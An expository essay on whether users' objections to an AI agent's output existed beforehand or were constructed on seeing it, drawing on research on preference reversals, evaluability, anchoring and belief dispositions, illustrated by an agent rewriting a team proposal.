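# Constructed Preferences and Objections Users Form Only After Seeing an AI Agent's Result

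## What it means for an objection to exist before the result

An AI agent is a software system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task for a person through a series of actions, such as reading, rewriting and sending files, without asking for direction at each step. Because instructions leave a good deal out, users sometimes voice an objection for the first time after seeing the result. These late objections bear on a dispute in psychology and philosophy, much older than AI agents, about whether people already have preferences before they need them or form them when the need arises.

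Suppose several people on a team have drafted a proposal for a client. The sections differ in tone, and some are still half in note form. A user on the team asks an agent to turn the draft into a finished document. The agent correctly predicts that the text will end up in a uniform voice. After reading the document, the user finds nothing wrong with its facts or structure but objects that it no longer sounds like the team.

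The agent forecast the text correctly but did not know how the user would value it. Whether it could have known depends partly on whether the user's preference existed yet. The sentence the user speaks is new, because it is about a document that did not exist an hour ago, but the preference behind it may be older. A preference is an attitude that ranks one option above another, or counts a feature of an option for or against it. In this case, the feature is the sound of the team's own writing.

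### Four possible origins

The user may have consciously held the objection but not stated it. For example, while typing the request, the user may have thought that the agent shouldn't erase people's individual styles, but assumed this was too obvious to write down. In that case, the preference already existed in the most straightforward sense, and the agent could have learned of it by asking one question.

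The user may also have held the underlying value without thinking of it at the time. This user has liked the team's way of writing for years and has defended it to colleagues, but the request was about getting a document out by Friday, and nothing in the situation brought style to mind. If the agent had asked for further requirements, the user would have had none to give. A question that mentioned voice might have reminded them.

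The user may also have thought about the matter beforehand and mispredicted their own reaction. Suppose the agent announced the uniform voice in advance, and the user expected to like a smooth, professional proposal but was not pleased when it arrived. The user's affective forecast, a prediction of how one will feel about a future event, was wrong. Asking the user in advance would not have helped, because they would have sincerely given a mistaken answer.

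Finally, the user may have formed the objection from the result and the way the agent presented it. Such a user had no view about voice beforehand. The agent set the finished text beside the rough draft, and the contrast made the lost turns of phrase stand out. If the agent had sent only the clean document, the user might have forwarded it to the client without objecting. The objection then expresses a constructed preference, which a person forms while judging or choosing, partly in response to how the question and options are presented.

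An objection can have several origins at once. A user may have mildly liked the team's style, underestimated how much its absence would bother them, and felt only a faint unease that became an objection because they saw the old and new texts side by side. It still makes sense to ask how much each origin contributed. The user's words don't settle this, because "I wanted it to sound like us" is a natural thing to say in all of these cases, including the one in which the user had no such preference until they saw the result.

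The origin of an objection affects what an agent might do before it acts. A preview is any display of a planned action or its expected result before the agent acts, such as a sentence announcing the uniform voice or a sample paragraph. A dry run is a preview that the agent makes by executing the task without lasting effects, in this case by rewriting a copy of the team's draft. A sentence of warning is enough for a user who had a conscious wish and forgot to state it. A dry run is more informative because it shows the whole text, but it also gives the user everything needed to form a new objection. An objection to a dry run is easy to address because the team's draft hasn't changed yet, but the user may have formed it only after seeing the dry run.

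### Three umpires

Classical economic theory assumes that preferences are complete and transitive, as the psychologist Paul Slovic explains in *The Construction of Preference*. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the person prefers one, prefers the other or is indifferent. They are transitive if a person who prefers x to y and y to z also prefers x to z. A user with complete preferences already ranks a proposal in one uniform voice against a proposal in the team's voice, even if they have never thought about either. If they object only after seeing the result, they are either reporting that ranking late or responding to something they have just learned about the document.

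The theory also requires what Slovic calls invariance, meaning that a person's ranking must not depend on the description of the options or the method of asking. A user breaks this rule by welcoming "a consistent professional voice" but rejecting "a text that has lost the team's voice" when both phrases describe the same document. Experimenters have found many such failures, including preference reversals, in which people choose one option but put a higher price on the other.

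Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler set out the alternatives in 1990 with a joke about three baseball umpires, and Slovic opens his review with it. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them."

The umpire who calls them as he sees them represents the view that values exist, as body temperature does, and that people read them as best they can, possibly with bias. On this view, the user always had a taste for the team's voice but overlooked or misread it. The umpire who calls them as they are represents the view that people know their values directly, as they know the multiplication table. A user who said nothing about voice was then either keeping quiet, which makes the late objection an admission, or indifferent, which makes it a change of mind. The last umpire represents the view that people commonly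 construct values while answering questions about them. On this view, the user had no correct report to give before being asked or shown anything. Tversky and Thaler judged the research they reviewed most compatible with this last view.

Even the last umpire in the joke accepts that a ball crossed the plate at a certain height before he made the call. He denies only that it was a strike before then. Similarly, a user who constructs an objection while reading starts with loyalty to colleagues, taste in prose and memories of earlier clients. The dispute is over whether these already amounted to a preference about this proposal.

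Slovic also limits the claim to options that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgical treatments. In such decisions, he says, people do not read their preferences off a "master list". The claim may or may not apply to the voice of a proposal. Someone who edits proposals every week probably has settled tastes, but someone who has never seen colleagues' prose after an agent has rewritten it is looking at something unfamiliar, even if the document is ordinary. As an alternative to a purely constructive view, *The Synthesis of Preference* proposes combining it with inherent preferences, stable likings and aversions that a person is supposed to have before any test.

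If people construct their preferences when asked, a question can help create the preference it asks about. Slovic quotes a paper he wrote with Robin Gregory and Sarah Lichtenstein about surveys that ask people what environmental improvements are worth to them. According to the paper, if respondents construct their values during the survey, its designers work more like architects, who build something defensible, than like archaeologists, who uncover what is there. An agent that asks "Should this keep the team's voice?" before rewriting could be uncovering a preference or helping to build one, and the user's "yes" would look the same in both cases.

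### Two senses of "constructed"

People disagree about construction partly because the word has two meanings, which Warren, McGraw and Van Boven (2011) distinguish in *Values and preferences*. Each meaning has different consequences for the proposal.

In one sense, a preference is constructed if it changes across contexts. Warren and his co-authors hold that preferences are always constructed in this sense, because context influences nearly every part of judgment and choice. Their motivating example is that preferences depend on goals, which shift with the situation. But a preference that varies with context can still be old. A user might want the team's own voice in a proposal to a client of ten years and a neutral voice in a public tender, and might have had both preferences for most of their career. Evidence that the user's preference varies with the situation therefore does not show that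 the objection was new.

In the other sense, a preference is constructed if the person calculates it while making the judgment. Warren and colleagues think the useful question is how much the person calculates, which depends on their goals, cognitive constraints and experience. A user who has signed off on a hundred proposals may remember a verdict that a newcomer would have to calculate.

Having to work out an objection does not prove that it is new in any deep sense. Most people have to work out 17 × 24, but the answer is 408 whoever does the calculation and in whatever order. A user may reach an objection in the same way, by reasoning that the client hired this team for its people, that a proposal should let the client hear those people, and that this text therefore will not do. If the user would have reached the same verdict by any reasonable route, it already followed from the user's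 values before the document existed, even though nobody had yet drawn the conclusion.

The strong claim is that there was no fact about the user's preference until the result appeared. This holds only if both senses apply. The user must have formed the judgment on the spot, and incidental features of the occasion, such as layout or wording, must have determined what it was. People often treat evidence for one of these conditions as evidence for both.

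It is not always obvious which features are incidental. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues point out in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* that the traditional tests of coherent choice assume that the context carries no relevant information. Setting the draft beside the finished text may exaggerate a difference, but it also shows the user what the rewriting removed. On their account, people must construct preferences at least some of the time, and doing so is rational if they do it reasonably. An objection that a user forms only after seeing the result can therefore still be a good one.

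### Having an attitude and being disposed to form one

Philosophers have a more precise distinction that helps with this problem, though they drew it for beliefs. Robert Audi's 1994 paper "Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe" separates two conditions that are easy to confuse. A person with a dispositional belief already holds the belief but doesn't have it in mind, while a person with a disposition to believe doesn't yet hold the belief but would form it if something prompted them to. Both people will assent when prompted.

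The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) illustrates the first condition with Harry, who thinks plaid ties are hideous. He rarely thinks about this, but he still holds the opinion while thinking about lunch. *Eliminating the Problem of Stored Beliefs* (Frise, 2018) discusses a contrasting example from Alvin Goldman, in which a train passenger has woken from a nap but not yet opened his eyes. He would form many beliefs about the landscape outside just by opening them, but he does not have those beliefs yet.

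The user may be like Harry, who already disliked flattened prose, or like the passenger, and form the objection only on opening the document. Frise offers two ways to tell these cases apart, one of which concerns new information. Philosophers who take a belief to be a set of dispositions exclude any disposition that depends on taking in something new through the senses, so the passenger does not count as believing anything about the landscape. By this test, an objection that the user could have reached only by reading the finished text did not exist beforehand, while one that the user would have reached on hearing "it may stop sounding like you" more plausibly did.

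The other way concerns familiarity. As a first approximation, Frise credits a person with a belief, in a derivative sense, if she is disposed to believe it, is disposed to think that she believed it before, and is not disposed to think that her latest attitude was something else. The passenger fails this test because the landscape would be news to him. The user passes if the objection feels like an old conviction rather than a discovery. The definition is reasonable, but that feeling is weak evidence that the objection existed before the result. Frise notes that, on the standard view in psychology, memory keeps fragments and rebuilds the rest at the moment of recall, so what a leading question suggests can become part of the recollection. Reading a document without the team's voice may partly produce the user's feeling of having always cared about it.

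A user who states no objection beforehand may still have one. In *Knowledge Entails Dispositional Belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) discuss Kate, who has memorized the year of Queen Elizabeth's death for a history test. When the teacher announces that one minute is left, Kate panics, her mind goes blank, and she writes "1603" with the sense that she is guessing. Rose and Schaffer argue that she believed it throughout and that panic masked the belief, much as careful packaging keeps a glass from breaking although the glass is still fragile. A hurried user who says "no, nothing on style" may be in the same position. Kate's correct answer is evidence that she remembered the year, since she would hardly have written it otherwise. A preference can't be checked against a correct answer, and the nearest substitute is past conduct, such as earlier documents in which the user restored colleagues'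 phrasing after an editor had smoothed it away.

Many cases fall between Harry and the passenger. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes tacit beliefs, which a person has never considered but would immediately agree with, such as the belief that Ronald McDonald was not president of the United States. One proposal is that people implicitly believe whatever they can swiftly derive from their explicit beliefs. But swiftness is a matter of degree, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, so this proposal doesn't sharply separate what a person implicitly believes from what merely follows from their beliefs. A user who believes that clients buy the people and not the paper may be one quick step from wanting to keep the team's voice, while another user might need ten minutes and some help to get there.

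Whether the objection existed before the result therefore depends on what one requires. If the user must already have had the attitude, the objection existed for the user who kept quiet and for the user who did not call the value to mind, but not for the user who formed it from the display. The user who mispredicted is hard to classify, because they sincerely expected to like what later bothered them. If a disposition to form the attitude is enough, the objection existed in every case. That standard is too weak, because anyone who forms an objection under certain conditions was disposed to form it under those conditions. The user who objected after a side-by-side display was also disposed to approve the clean document if shown it alone. By this standard, the objection and the approval both existed beforehand, so the agent cannot learn from either what the user wanted.

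Ordinary usage doesn't decide the matter either. Rose and Schaffer discuss a survey in which Blake Myers-Schulz and Eric Schwitzgebel gave respondents Kate's story and four like it. Most respondents said that the characters knew the fact in question, but only a minority said that they believed it. When Rose and Schaffer reworded the questions to bring out the dispositional sense of belief, the pattern reversed. So a user and a developer could agree on every fact about the user and still disagree about whether an objection "was there all along."

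Adopting the strictest reading does not solve the problem. Frise argues from the findings on memory that if a belief requires a matching representation in the mind, people have no stored beliefs at all, not even about the phone in their pocket. Applied to preferences, this view would leave only the objections a user was consciously considering. Frise stays neutral on whether the view is correct.

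The analogy with belief fails at one point. The landscape outside the train exists whether or not the passenger looks, and it determines what he will believe when he does. Only the user's other values, rather than anything outside the user, could determine in this way whether the team's voice matters, and those values may not be definite enough. A conductor who knows the line can predict what the passenger will believe before he looks. If the user's values are definite enough, an agent that knew enough about the user and about how it would display the text might likewise correctly predict an objection the user did not yet have.

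## How preferences form during the judgment itself

To predict an objection a user does not yet have, an agent would need to know how people draw on their loyalties, tastes and memories when they judge something. Psychologists have mostly studied this with gambles, second-hand books and unpleasant noises. These are very different from a client proposal, but they let an experimenter change one detail of the question while keeping the options the same, and see whether the answer changes.

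### Choosing a bet and pricing a bet

In the 1960s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic noticed that people's choices between gambles depended mostly on the odds, while the prices they named depended mostly on the sums at stake. They reasoned that they could design two bets so that a person would choose one but ask more money for the other. Their 1971 experiments confirmed this, and in 1973 they reported the same result from the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas.

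Slovic describes a typical pair from the casino, in chips worth 25 cents each. The safe bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The long shot gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. On average they pay the same:

- Safe bet: (11 × 12 − 1 × 24) / 12 = 9 chips
- Long shot: (2 × 79 − 10 × 5) / 12 = 9 chips

Players first chose between a safe bet and a long shot, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the two bets about equally often but priced the long shot higher about 88% of the time. Among players who had chosen the safe bet, 87% asked more for the long shot.

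These answers conflict with procedure invariance, the part of the invariance rule that concerns the method of asking. If procedure invariance holds, a player's lowest selling price for a bet is the sum they value as much as the bet. A player might choose the safe bet but price it at 8 chips and the long shot at 12. This player prefers the safe bet to the long shot, values the long shot the same as 12 chips, prefers 12 chips to 8, and values 8 chips the same as the safe bet. Together, these preferences rank the safe bet above itself. An experimenter could sell this player the long shot for 12 chips, swap it for the safe bet, and buy the safe bet back for 8. The player would lose 4 chips without playing either bet, and would lose another 4 each time the experimenter repeated the trades.

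Either such a player's preferences are circular, or they differ between pricing and choosing. Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman separated these possibilities in 1990 by also offering a sum of cash between the two prices, such as 10 chips here. A player who priced the long shot at 12 chips should choose it over 10 chips. If they take the 10 chips instead, their price was too high by the standard of their own choices. Only 10% of the reversals were circular. The other 90% came from the change of method, and overpricing of the long shot was by far the largest source. Slovic adds that the word "overpricing" does not imply that choices show the true preference and prices distort it.

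People pricing a bet probably start from the amount they could win, because it is in the same units as the answer, and then adjust downward for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. When choosing between bets, they seem to give the odds more weight. When experimenters replaced the money with prizes such as a week's cinema pass or a dinner for two, reversals fell from 41% to 24%. In another experiment, a computer recorded how long people looked at each number. Those whose answers reversed spent a larger share of their time on the payoffs when pricing than when choosing.

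The same thing happens without gambles. When people chose between two highway safety programs, 67% picked the one that saved more lives at a higher cost per life. Other groups saw the same programs with one figure missing and filled in the value that would make the two equally attractive. Judging by those answers, only 4% would have picked the program that saved more lives. Slovic argues that choosing encourages people to go by the most important feature because that is easy to justify, while filling in a missing value makes them work out a trade-off.

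An agent could run into this with the team's proposal. If it asks "Which version do you prefer?", the user may decide on voice alone. If it asks "How much longer would you wait for a version in the team's voice?", the user has to answer in hours, and the number may be very small. The two answers could conflict even though the user has not changed their mind.

In 1979, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the preference reversal experiments and designed a study to discredit the finding, but the reversals persisted. Later researchers eliminated them in markets with repeated rounds, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, none of which are present when a user reads one finished proposal.

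### One document or two

Unlike the casino study, which varied the question, *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) varied how many options people saw. Hsee asked 116 students to imagine that they were studying music and wanted a second-hand music dictionary for between $10 and $50. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked like new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Students who saw only one dictionary offered about $24 for the intact one and $20 for the torn one, a difference that could have been chance (p = 0.1). Students who saw both offered more for the torn one, and this reversal was very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001).

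Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is obviously bad. In separate evaluation, where people judge one option alone, their judgment therefore depends mostly on the cover. In joint evaluation, where they judge options side by side, they can see that one book has twice as many entries as the other, and the cover matters less.

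*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, a review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), shows how much a little background knowledge can change a judgment. The researchers asked 294 students to rate a university applicant from 0 to 10 by her score on an invented exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam gave nearly the same rating whatever her score, from 5.1 for a score of 1,100 to 5.8 for 1,400. Students who knew that possible scores ranged from 1,100 to 1,400 gave ratings from 3.0 for the lowest score to 8.3 for the highest.

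If this explanation is right, supplying the missing knowledge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested this with two CD changers. One had less sound distortion but held only 5 discs, while the other held 20. The table gives the average price people were willing to pay for each, along with the average salaries from a similar study of two job candidates. One candidate had written more programs in an unfamiliar computer language, and the other had better university grades.

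| Option | Seen together | Seen alone |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate with 70 programs, grade average 3.0 of 5 | $33,200 | $26,800 |
| Candidate with 10 programs, grade average 4.9 of 5 | $31,200 | $32,700 |
| CD changer with less distortion, 5 discs | $228 | $212 |
| CD changer with more distortion, 20 discs | $204 | $256 |
| Less distortion, 5 discs, usual range of distortion explained | $222 | $222 |
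| More distortion, 20 discs, usual range of distortion explained | $186 | $177 |

Once people knew the usual range of distortion, they offered more for the changer with better sound whether they saw one changer or both. So the reversal depends on what people know about an attribute, and it should be weaker in someone who already knows the range.

Separate evaluation can make people prefer an option that contains less of what they want. In a study by Hsee (1998), people judged a dinnerware set of 24 intact pieces more favorably than a set with the same 24 pieces, 7 more intact ones and a few broken ones, but only when they saw the sets separately. The number of options people see at once may also explain some of the results with gambles. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear?* reports two experiments in which people who saw gambles separately preferred the high-variance ones both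 when choosing and when pricing, which removed the usual conflict between the two methods.

*Did I Buy the Wrong Gadget?*, by Valacich, Wang and Jessup, reports the same pattern in two experiments with information technology products. It also reports that people who compared two products gave more importance to features that are hard to judge alone, while people who saw one product gave more importance to features that are easy to judge. Asking users what matters to them therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because their answer also depends on what they are shown.

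A user can easily judge the finished proposal's spelling, layout and consistency from the document alone, but it is harder to judge how much of the team's voice has gone without seeing the draft. The user will therefore probably weigh polish more heavily if they see only the finished proposal, and voice more heavily if they see both texts. Many cases fall in between because some users remember the draft. Hsee and colleagues note that people who look at houses one after another compare each house with the ones they remember. Similarly, a user who wrote a third of the draft can partly compare the two texts from memory even if the agent shows only the result, whereas a manager who never opened the draft cannot.

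The better way of looking depends on what the user cares about. The client will see only the finished document, so a user who wants to know how the client will react should perhaps read it without the comparison. But if the user cares about the voice because colleagues put work into it, the comparison brings out what they care about.

### Arbitrary first answers and orderly later ones

Both kinds of reversal show that preferences can change with the question or the display. They don't show how someone who started from an arbitrary answer could later seem to have had firm preferences all along. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) offer an explanation, which they first tested on 55 MIT business students.

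The students saw six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average retail price of about $70. They wrote down whether they would buy each one for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for each. Their answers could lead to a real purchase, and the rules made it in their interest to answer honestly. Students with numbers above the median stated values 57% to 107% higher than students with numbers below it. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest numbers offered $56 on average, and the fifth with the lowest offered $16.

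More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than a cordless trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. They knew which item in each pair was better but not what either was worth in dollars. Ariely and his co-authors call this combination coherent arbitrariness.

They explain it with a student whose digits are 25 and who would accept any price from $5 to $30 for the ordinary wine. Her range doesn't settle whether she would pay $25, so something incidental tips her toward yes. That answer becomes a precedent. If someone asks about the better wine a minute later, she will value it at more than $25 because she has just accepted $25 for the ordinary one. An observer who saw only her later answers would find them consistent and might conclude that she had known the value of wine from the start.

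To address the objection that students might not know enough about the products, the later experiments used a loud, high-pitched tone, which participants heard before pricing it. Participants first considered a hypothetical payment of 10 or 50 cents for hearing it again, then named the smallest payment they would accept for tones of different lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents. Both groups asked for more when the tone was longer, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

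The order of the tones also affected the price people asked. In a version with longer tones and higher stakes, people who began with the 600-second tone asked $5.16 to listen to it, while those who reached it after two shorter ones asked $7.15. The second group had started with a modest price for a short tone, then raised it for the longer ones to keep their answers in proportion. The initial number made no detectable difference to how participants ranked the tone against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. It had changed their price for the noise but apparently not how much they disliked it relative to other annoyances.

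This suggests that a late objection may be partly stable and partly arbitrary. The user may always have preferred the team's voice to a uniform one, just as the students preferred the better wine. But the point at which the loss of voice becomes unacceptable may depend partly on the first document the user accepts or rejects. If the user is in a hurry and accepts one proposal that has lost some of the team's voice, they may accept similar ones for months, and this consistency would look like a stable indifference to voice.

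Other researchers have had mixed success in repeating these results. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe a Swedish study that found the effect for five of six products and an American one that found it for none. In their own experiments, with 392 participants in total, they found strong effects near the middle of the range of earlier results. Neither the source of the starting number (a social security number or a random generator) nor the setting (a classroom or a laboratory) explained why the earlier studies disagreed. They also found no sign in the published results that researchers had suppressed failures. Effects were larger when the starting numbers covered more of the range of prices people would plausibly pay.

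The tones experiment has also been replicated, though the researchers who ran the replication considered it a failure. Prices differed by 28.57% between the low and high starting numbers, about half the original difference, according to a passage quoted by the research blog Data Colada. Other researchers have found weak effects or none in field experiments with real payments, and a large laboratory study that used a transparently random price for a bottle of wine found none. An irrelevant number can change what people say they will pay, but the threefold differences among the MIT students are not a good guide to how much. The effect is often perhaps half as large as in the original experiments, and in some settings it disappears.

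### How long a constructed preference lasts

An objection that a user constructs while judging a result may not last. Simon, Krawczyk and colleagues (2008), in *The Transience of Constructed Preferences*, tested how long constructed preferences last using hypothetical jobs. Their 28 students first rated features such as a short commute or a cubicle. They then chose between two job offers, each with two good features and two bad ones, and rated the features again. The new ratings favored the chosen job more strongly, with a combined score of support for it rising from 0.41 before the choice to 0.95 just after. A week later the score was 0.10, which was not reliably different from the score before the choice.

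In earlier experiments by members of the same group, most of this shift happened before people committed to a choice, so it is not just justification after the fact, as in choice blindness, where people defend a choice they never made. In the 2008 paper's second experiment, with 82 students, the shift faded within about 15 minutes in three of the four groups. The exception was the group that took a higher salary in return for a long commute and a cubicle.

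Students rated the importance of the features on which their chosen job was worse at 5.7 before the choice, on a scale from 0 to 8. The rating fell to 4.6 just after the choice and was still only about 4.8 a week later. This measure recovered more slowly than the others and did not clearly return to its starting point, but the experiment was too small to make much of this.

The shifts also strengthened existing preferences rather than reversing them. If reviewing a proposal works the same way, a user who is slightly uneasy about the uniform voice may feel strongly about it while deciding to send the proposal back, then feel only slightly uneasy again the next day. Simon and colleagues limit their conclusion to decisions that people stop thinking about after making them. A user who has to reopen the proposal every time the client writes may reconstruct the objection each time.

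These shifts faded in minutes, while the gap between the prices for the tones lasted a whole session. This may be because the participants who heard the tones had stated a price and kept answering the same kind of question, so they could stay consistent with their earlier answers. Simon's students, by contrast, learned that both companies had moved out of state and then thought about the job market afresh. If this is right, an objection that a user has put in writing could outlast the feeling that produced it.

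Experience makes preferences more stable, but some kinds help more than others. Hoeffler and Ariely (1999), in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, gave 84 students different introductions to a set of annoying sounds, which varied in loudness, length and the number of points they earned. Some students only read descriptions, and some also heard the sounds. Others chose from pairs in which one sound was plainly worse, and the rest chose from pairs that required a trade-off. All the students then made 45 choices and rated the sounds.

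Hoeffler and Ariely counted how often a student chose a sound that they later rated below the alternative. They conclude that hard trade-offs stabilize preferences fastest, although the groups did not differ significantly in their total number of inconsistencies. They found more clearly that students who had practiced on easy choices were more confident in their preferences than those who had practiced on hard ones, but their choices were no more consistent.

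In another of their experiments, 39 students made twelve choices, each among three microwave ovens. The students became faster and more consistent with practice: 60% of their choices in the first half conflicted with the ratings they gave at the end, compared with 49% in the second half. Random choices would have conflicted about two-thirds of the time, so even after practice the students were far from having a fixed ranking.

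A user who has edited hundreds of documents, and often had to decide whether to keep a colleague's awkward but lively sentence, has probably developed a stable view of voice. Someone who has only glanced at hundreds of an agent's documents and clicked "accept" may feel just as sure and still be swayed by how the next result is displayed. Hoeffler and Ariely think people construct preferences in a new area and develop stable ones with experience. The marketing scholar Itamar Simonson would add inherent preferences to this account.

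### Labile values and the case for calling them reasonable

Slovic calls preferences labile when they shift easily with the wording of a question or the form of the answer. In 1980, he, Baruch Fischhoff and Lichtenstein had argued that such shifts are to be expected when an issue is complex and unfamiliar, because people may then have poorly formed or even contradictory values. No neutral way of asking would avoid the problem, since any question must use some wording and call for some form of answer.

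They advised questioners to admit that they help create the respondent's values and to work through the issue with the respondent, advice that anticipated the later comparison of survey designers to architects. They acknowledged that this might not succeed, because even the most careful questioning may leave basic contradictions in place. Slovic reports that the philosopher Douglas MacLean drew a similar lesson for medicine: if a doctor's explanation helps construct the patient's preference, the doctor is still responsible for the decision after handing it to the patient. An agent that asks nothing also influences the user's preferences, because the user then forms them in response to the finished document.

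McKenzie and colleagues argue that shifting preferences, which may look like a weakness, often result from sensible learning. They propose testing whether people's preferences change in line with what the context gives them reason to believe.

Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie applied this test to the job candidates. They showed students one or both candidates and asked them to estimate the low, average and high numbers of programs among all the applicants. The estimates depended on whom the students had seen. Those who had seen only the candidate with 70 programs, for example, had reason to think that such numbers were normal. Sher and McKenzie then gave these estimates as background information to a second group of students. The reversal reappeared, even though each student in this group saw and judged only one candidate. The first group's beliefs about the applicants were enough to produce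 the reversal, so explaining it didn't require assuming that people weigh attributes inconsistently.

McKenzie and colleagues extend the argument to wording. Speakers tend to describe a treatment by its survival rate when they think the rate is relatively high, so a listener who responds better to "90% survival" than to "10% mortality" is responding to real information. The wording had less effect in experiments that blocked such inferences. In a study of how adding a third product changes people's choice between two others, inferences about the market explained most of the change, though the actual effects were somewhat larger than the inferences predicted.

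The reply works best when people lack information that the context can supply. It is less convincing for the casino bets, where players could see all the odds and payoffs, and for the social security numbers. Yoon and colleagues cite two experiments in which 34% and 15% of participants said these numbers were informative. But when Ariely and colleagues gave people three different starting numbers in turn, the first had more influence on the final price than the most recent one. If people had treated the numbers as evidence, the order should not have mattered. McKenzie and colleagues do not claim that people construct preferences rationally in every respect.

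They also warn that a reasonable inference from an unrepresentative context will be wrong. This applies to a user who sees the rough draft beside the finished proposal. The team could never have sent the draft, with its half-written notes, so the real alternative was a finished proposal in the team's own voice, which the user has not seen. From the two texts on the screen, the user might reasonably but wrongly conclude that any finished version had to lose the voice, and withdraw a good objection. Or they might assume that the agent could have kept every lively phrase without making the proposal worse, and object more strongly than they would if they saw such a version.

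## Values people hold but do not bring to mind

Comparing the rough draft with the finished proposal can bother a user only if the rewriting removed something they care about. Two team members could read both texts, and one might miss a colleague's turns of phrase while the other sees only corrected grammar. Since they saw the same texts, most of the difference probably comes from what they already cared about.

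Many late objections may come from values the user held all along but did not think of while typing the request. The best evidence comes from experiments in which people tried to list everything they wanted from an important decision but left out about half.

### What people leave off their own lists

Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, ran three such experiments with business students. They use "objective" to mean anything a person wants to achieve through a decision. In Study 1, 84 full-time MBA students imagined that they had not yet chosen a business school, and each wrote down every objective relevant to the choice. They then turned the page to a master list of 28 objectives, including geographic location, the availability of electives and the potential for personal growth, and ticked the ones that mattered to them.

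Next, the students matched the two lists by marking each ticked objective with the letter of the handwritten line it corresponded to, if there was one. One broad handwritten objective could match several on the master list. A ticked objective without a letter is a recognized objective, one that a person fails to list unaided but marks as relevant when shown it. Finally, the students ranked their ten most important objectives.

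The 62 students who completed the task correctly wrote down 7.4 objectives on average and ticked 13.6 on a list. Of those they ticked, 6.0 matched something they had written and 7.6 did not. The omissions included high priorities, since 71% of the students had left out at least one of their own top five objectives and 10% had left out the most important one. Still, students had left out only 1.4 of their top five on average.

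These rankings might be biased, because the students had just seen which objectives they had thought of themselves. They might have ranked those higher to look competent, or been so struck by their omissions that they ranked the omitted ones higher. The 70 executive MBA students in Study 2 therefore circled their top ten without ranking them, then ranked them by email about a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones had been their own. This time 35% had failed to think of their most important objective themselves. Within the top ten, where 1 is the most important, recognized objectives had an average rank of 5.8, against 5.1 for those the students had thought of themselves.

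Both groups had already chosen a business school, and they wrote their lists in a single sitting. The 28 students in Study 3 were looking for a summer internship at the time. They had a week to think about their objectives, a reminder halfway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still missed about half of their objectives. The experiment doesn't show how much the week helped, because it had no comparison group with less time.

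| Average per student | Study 1: business school | Study 2: business school | Study 3: internship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives ticked on the master list | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Ticked and already listed unaided | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Ticked but not listed unaided | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

Ralph Keeney found something similar at Seagate Software, a company that the disc-drive maker Seagate had assembled from about a dozen acquisitions. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, asked about their hopes for the company, and prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders. He then sent each a written list to correct. Together they produced 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14, and only one named more than half.

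The managers agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because the managers approved a joint list as a group instead of ticking items privately. A manager could accept a colleague's objective as good for the company without ever having held it. The case still resembles the team's proposal in that the user who types the request may know only some of what the team wants.

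### Did the list remind people or give them ideas?

Students may have picked up the recognized objectives from the master list rather than already held them. Similarly, a user who ticks "sounds like our team" for the proposal may be remembering an old concern or may find the idea appealing on first reading.

Bond and colleagues checked several other explanations, including that students had been lazy when writing their own lists. If so, those who wrote the fewest objectives should have recognized the most afterwards. In Study 1, however, the correlation between the number written and the number recognized was slightly positive (0.18) and not statistically different from zero. Nearly all the students had also written some objectives that they later left out of their top ten, which suggests that they took the task seriously.

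It seems unlikely that students ticked extra items just to seem thorough, because they answered anonymously and would have had little reason to rate such items as highly important later. In Study 3, students rated the importance of their objectives from 1 to 9 about five days after ticking them. They gave an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had listed themselves and 6.8 to the recognized ones. The researchers added an objective that no student had mentioned and that was not on the master list, "allows me to mentor other employees", and it scored 2.9. Improving communication skills, which was on the master list but had been ticked by only five students, scored 4.7.

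These controls make laziness and indiscriminate ticking unlikely, but they don't show that the students had the objectives before they read the list. A student who had never thought about meeting senior managers could read that item, see its point at once and sincerely rate it highly five days later. The delay is some evidence that the objectives already existed, since the shifts in preference that Simon and colleagues produced with job offers had largely faded after a week. But Bond's students read the same objectives again when they rated them, so they could have formed the same opinion twice.

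The matching procedure probably made the students' own lists look more complete than they were. For example, one student matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to "helps me make good networking contacts". With stricter matching, even more of the ticked objectives would have counted as recognized, but their origin would still be unknown.

A better test would prompt people to find more objectives without telling them what those objectives might be. The same researchers later ran one.

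### Narrow thinking, shallow thinking and better prompts

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) first asked 94 students to list their objectives for choosing a poster, tick others on a longer list, and explain why they had missed any. Of the 78 who gave a usable explanation, 49% described thinking too narrowly, for instance by getting stuck on a few aspects of the choice, and another 36% described not giving it enough thought. These explanations are only suggestive, because the question included a statement that people are often surprised by how much they miss, and people are not always good at explaining their own lapses.

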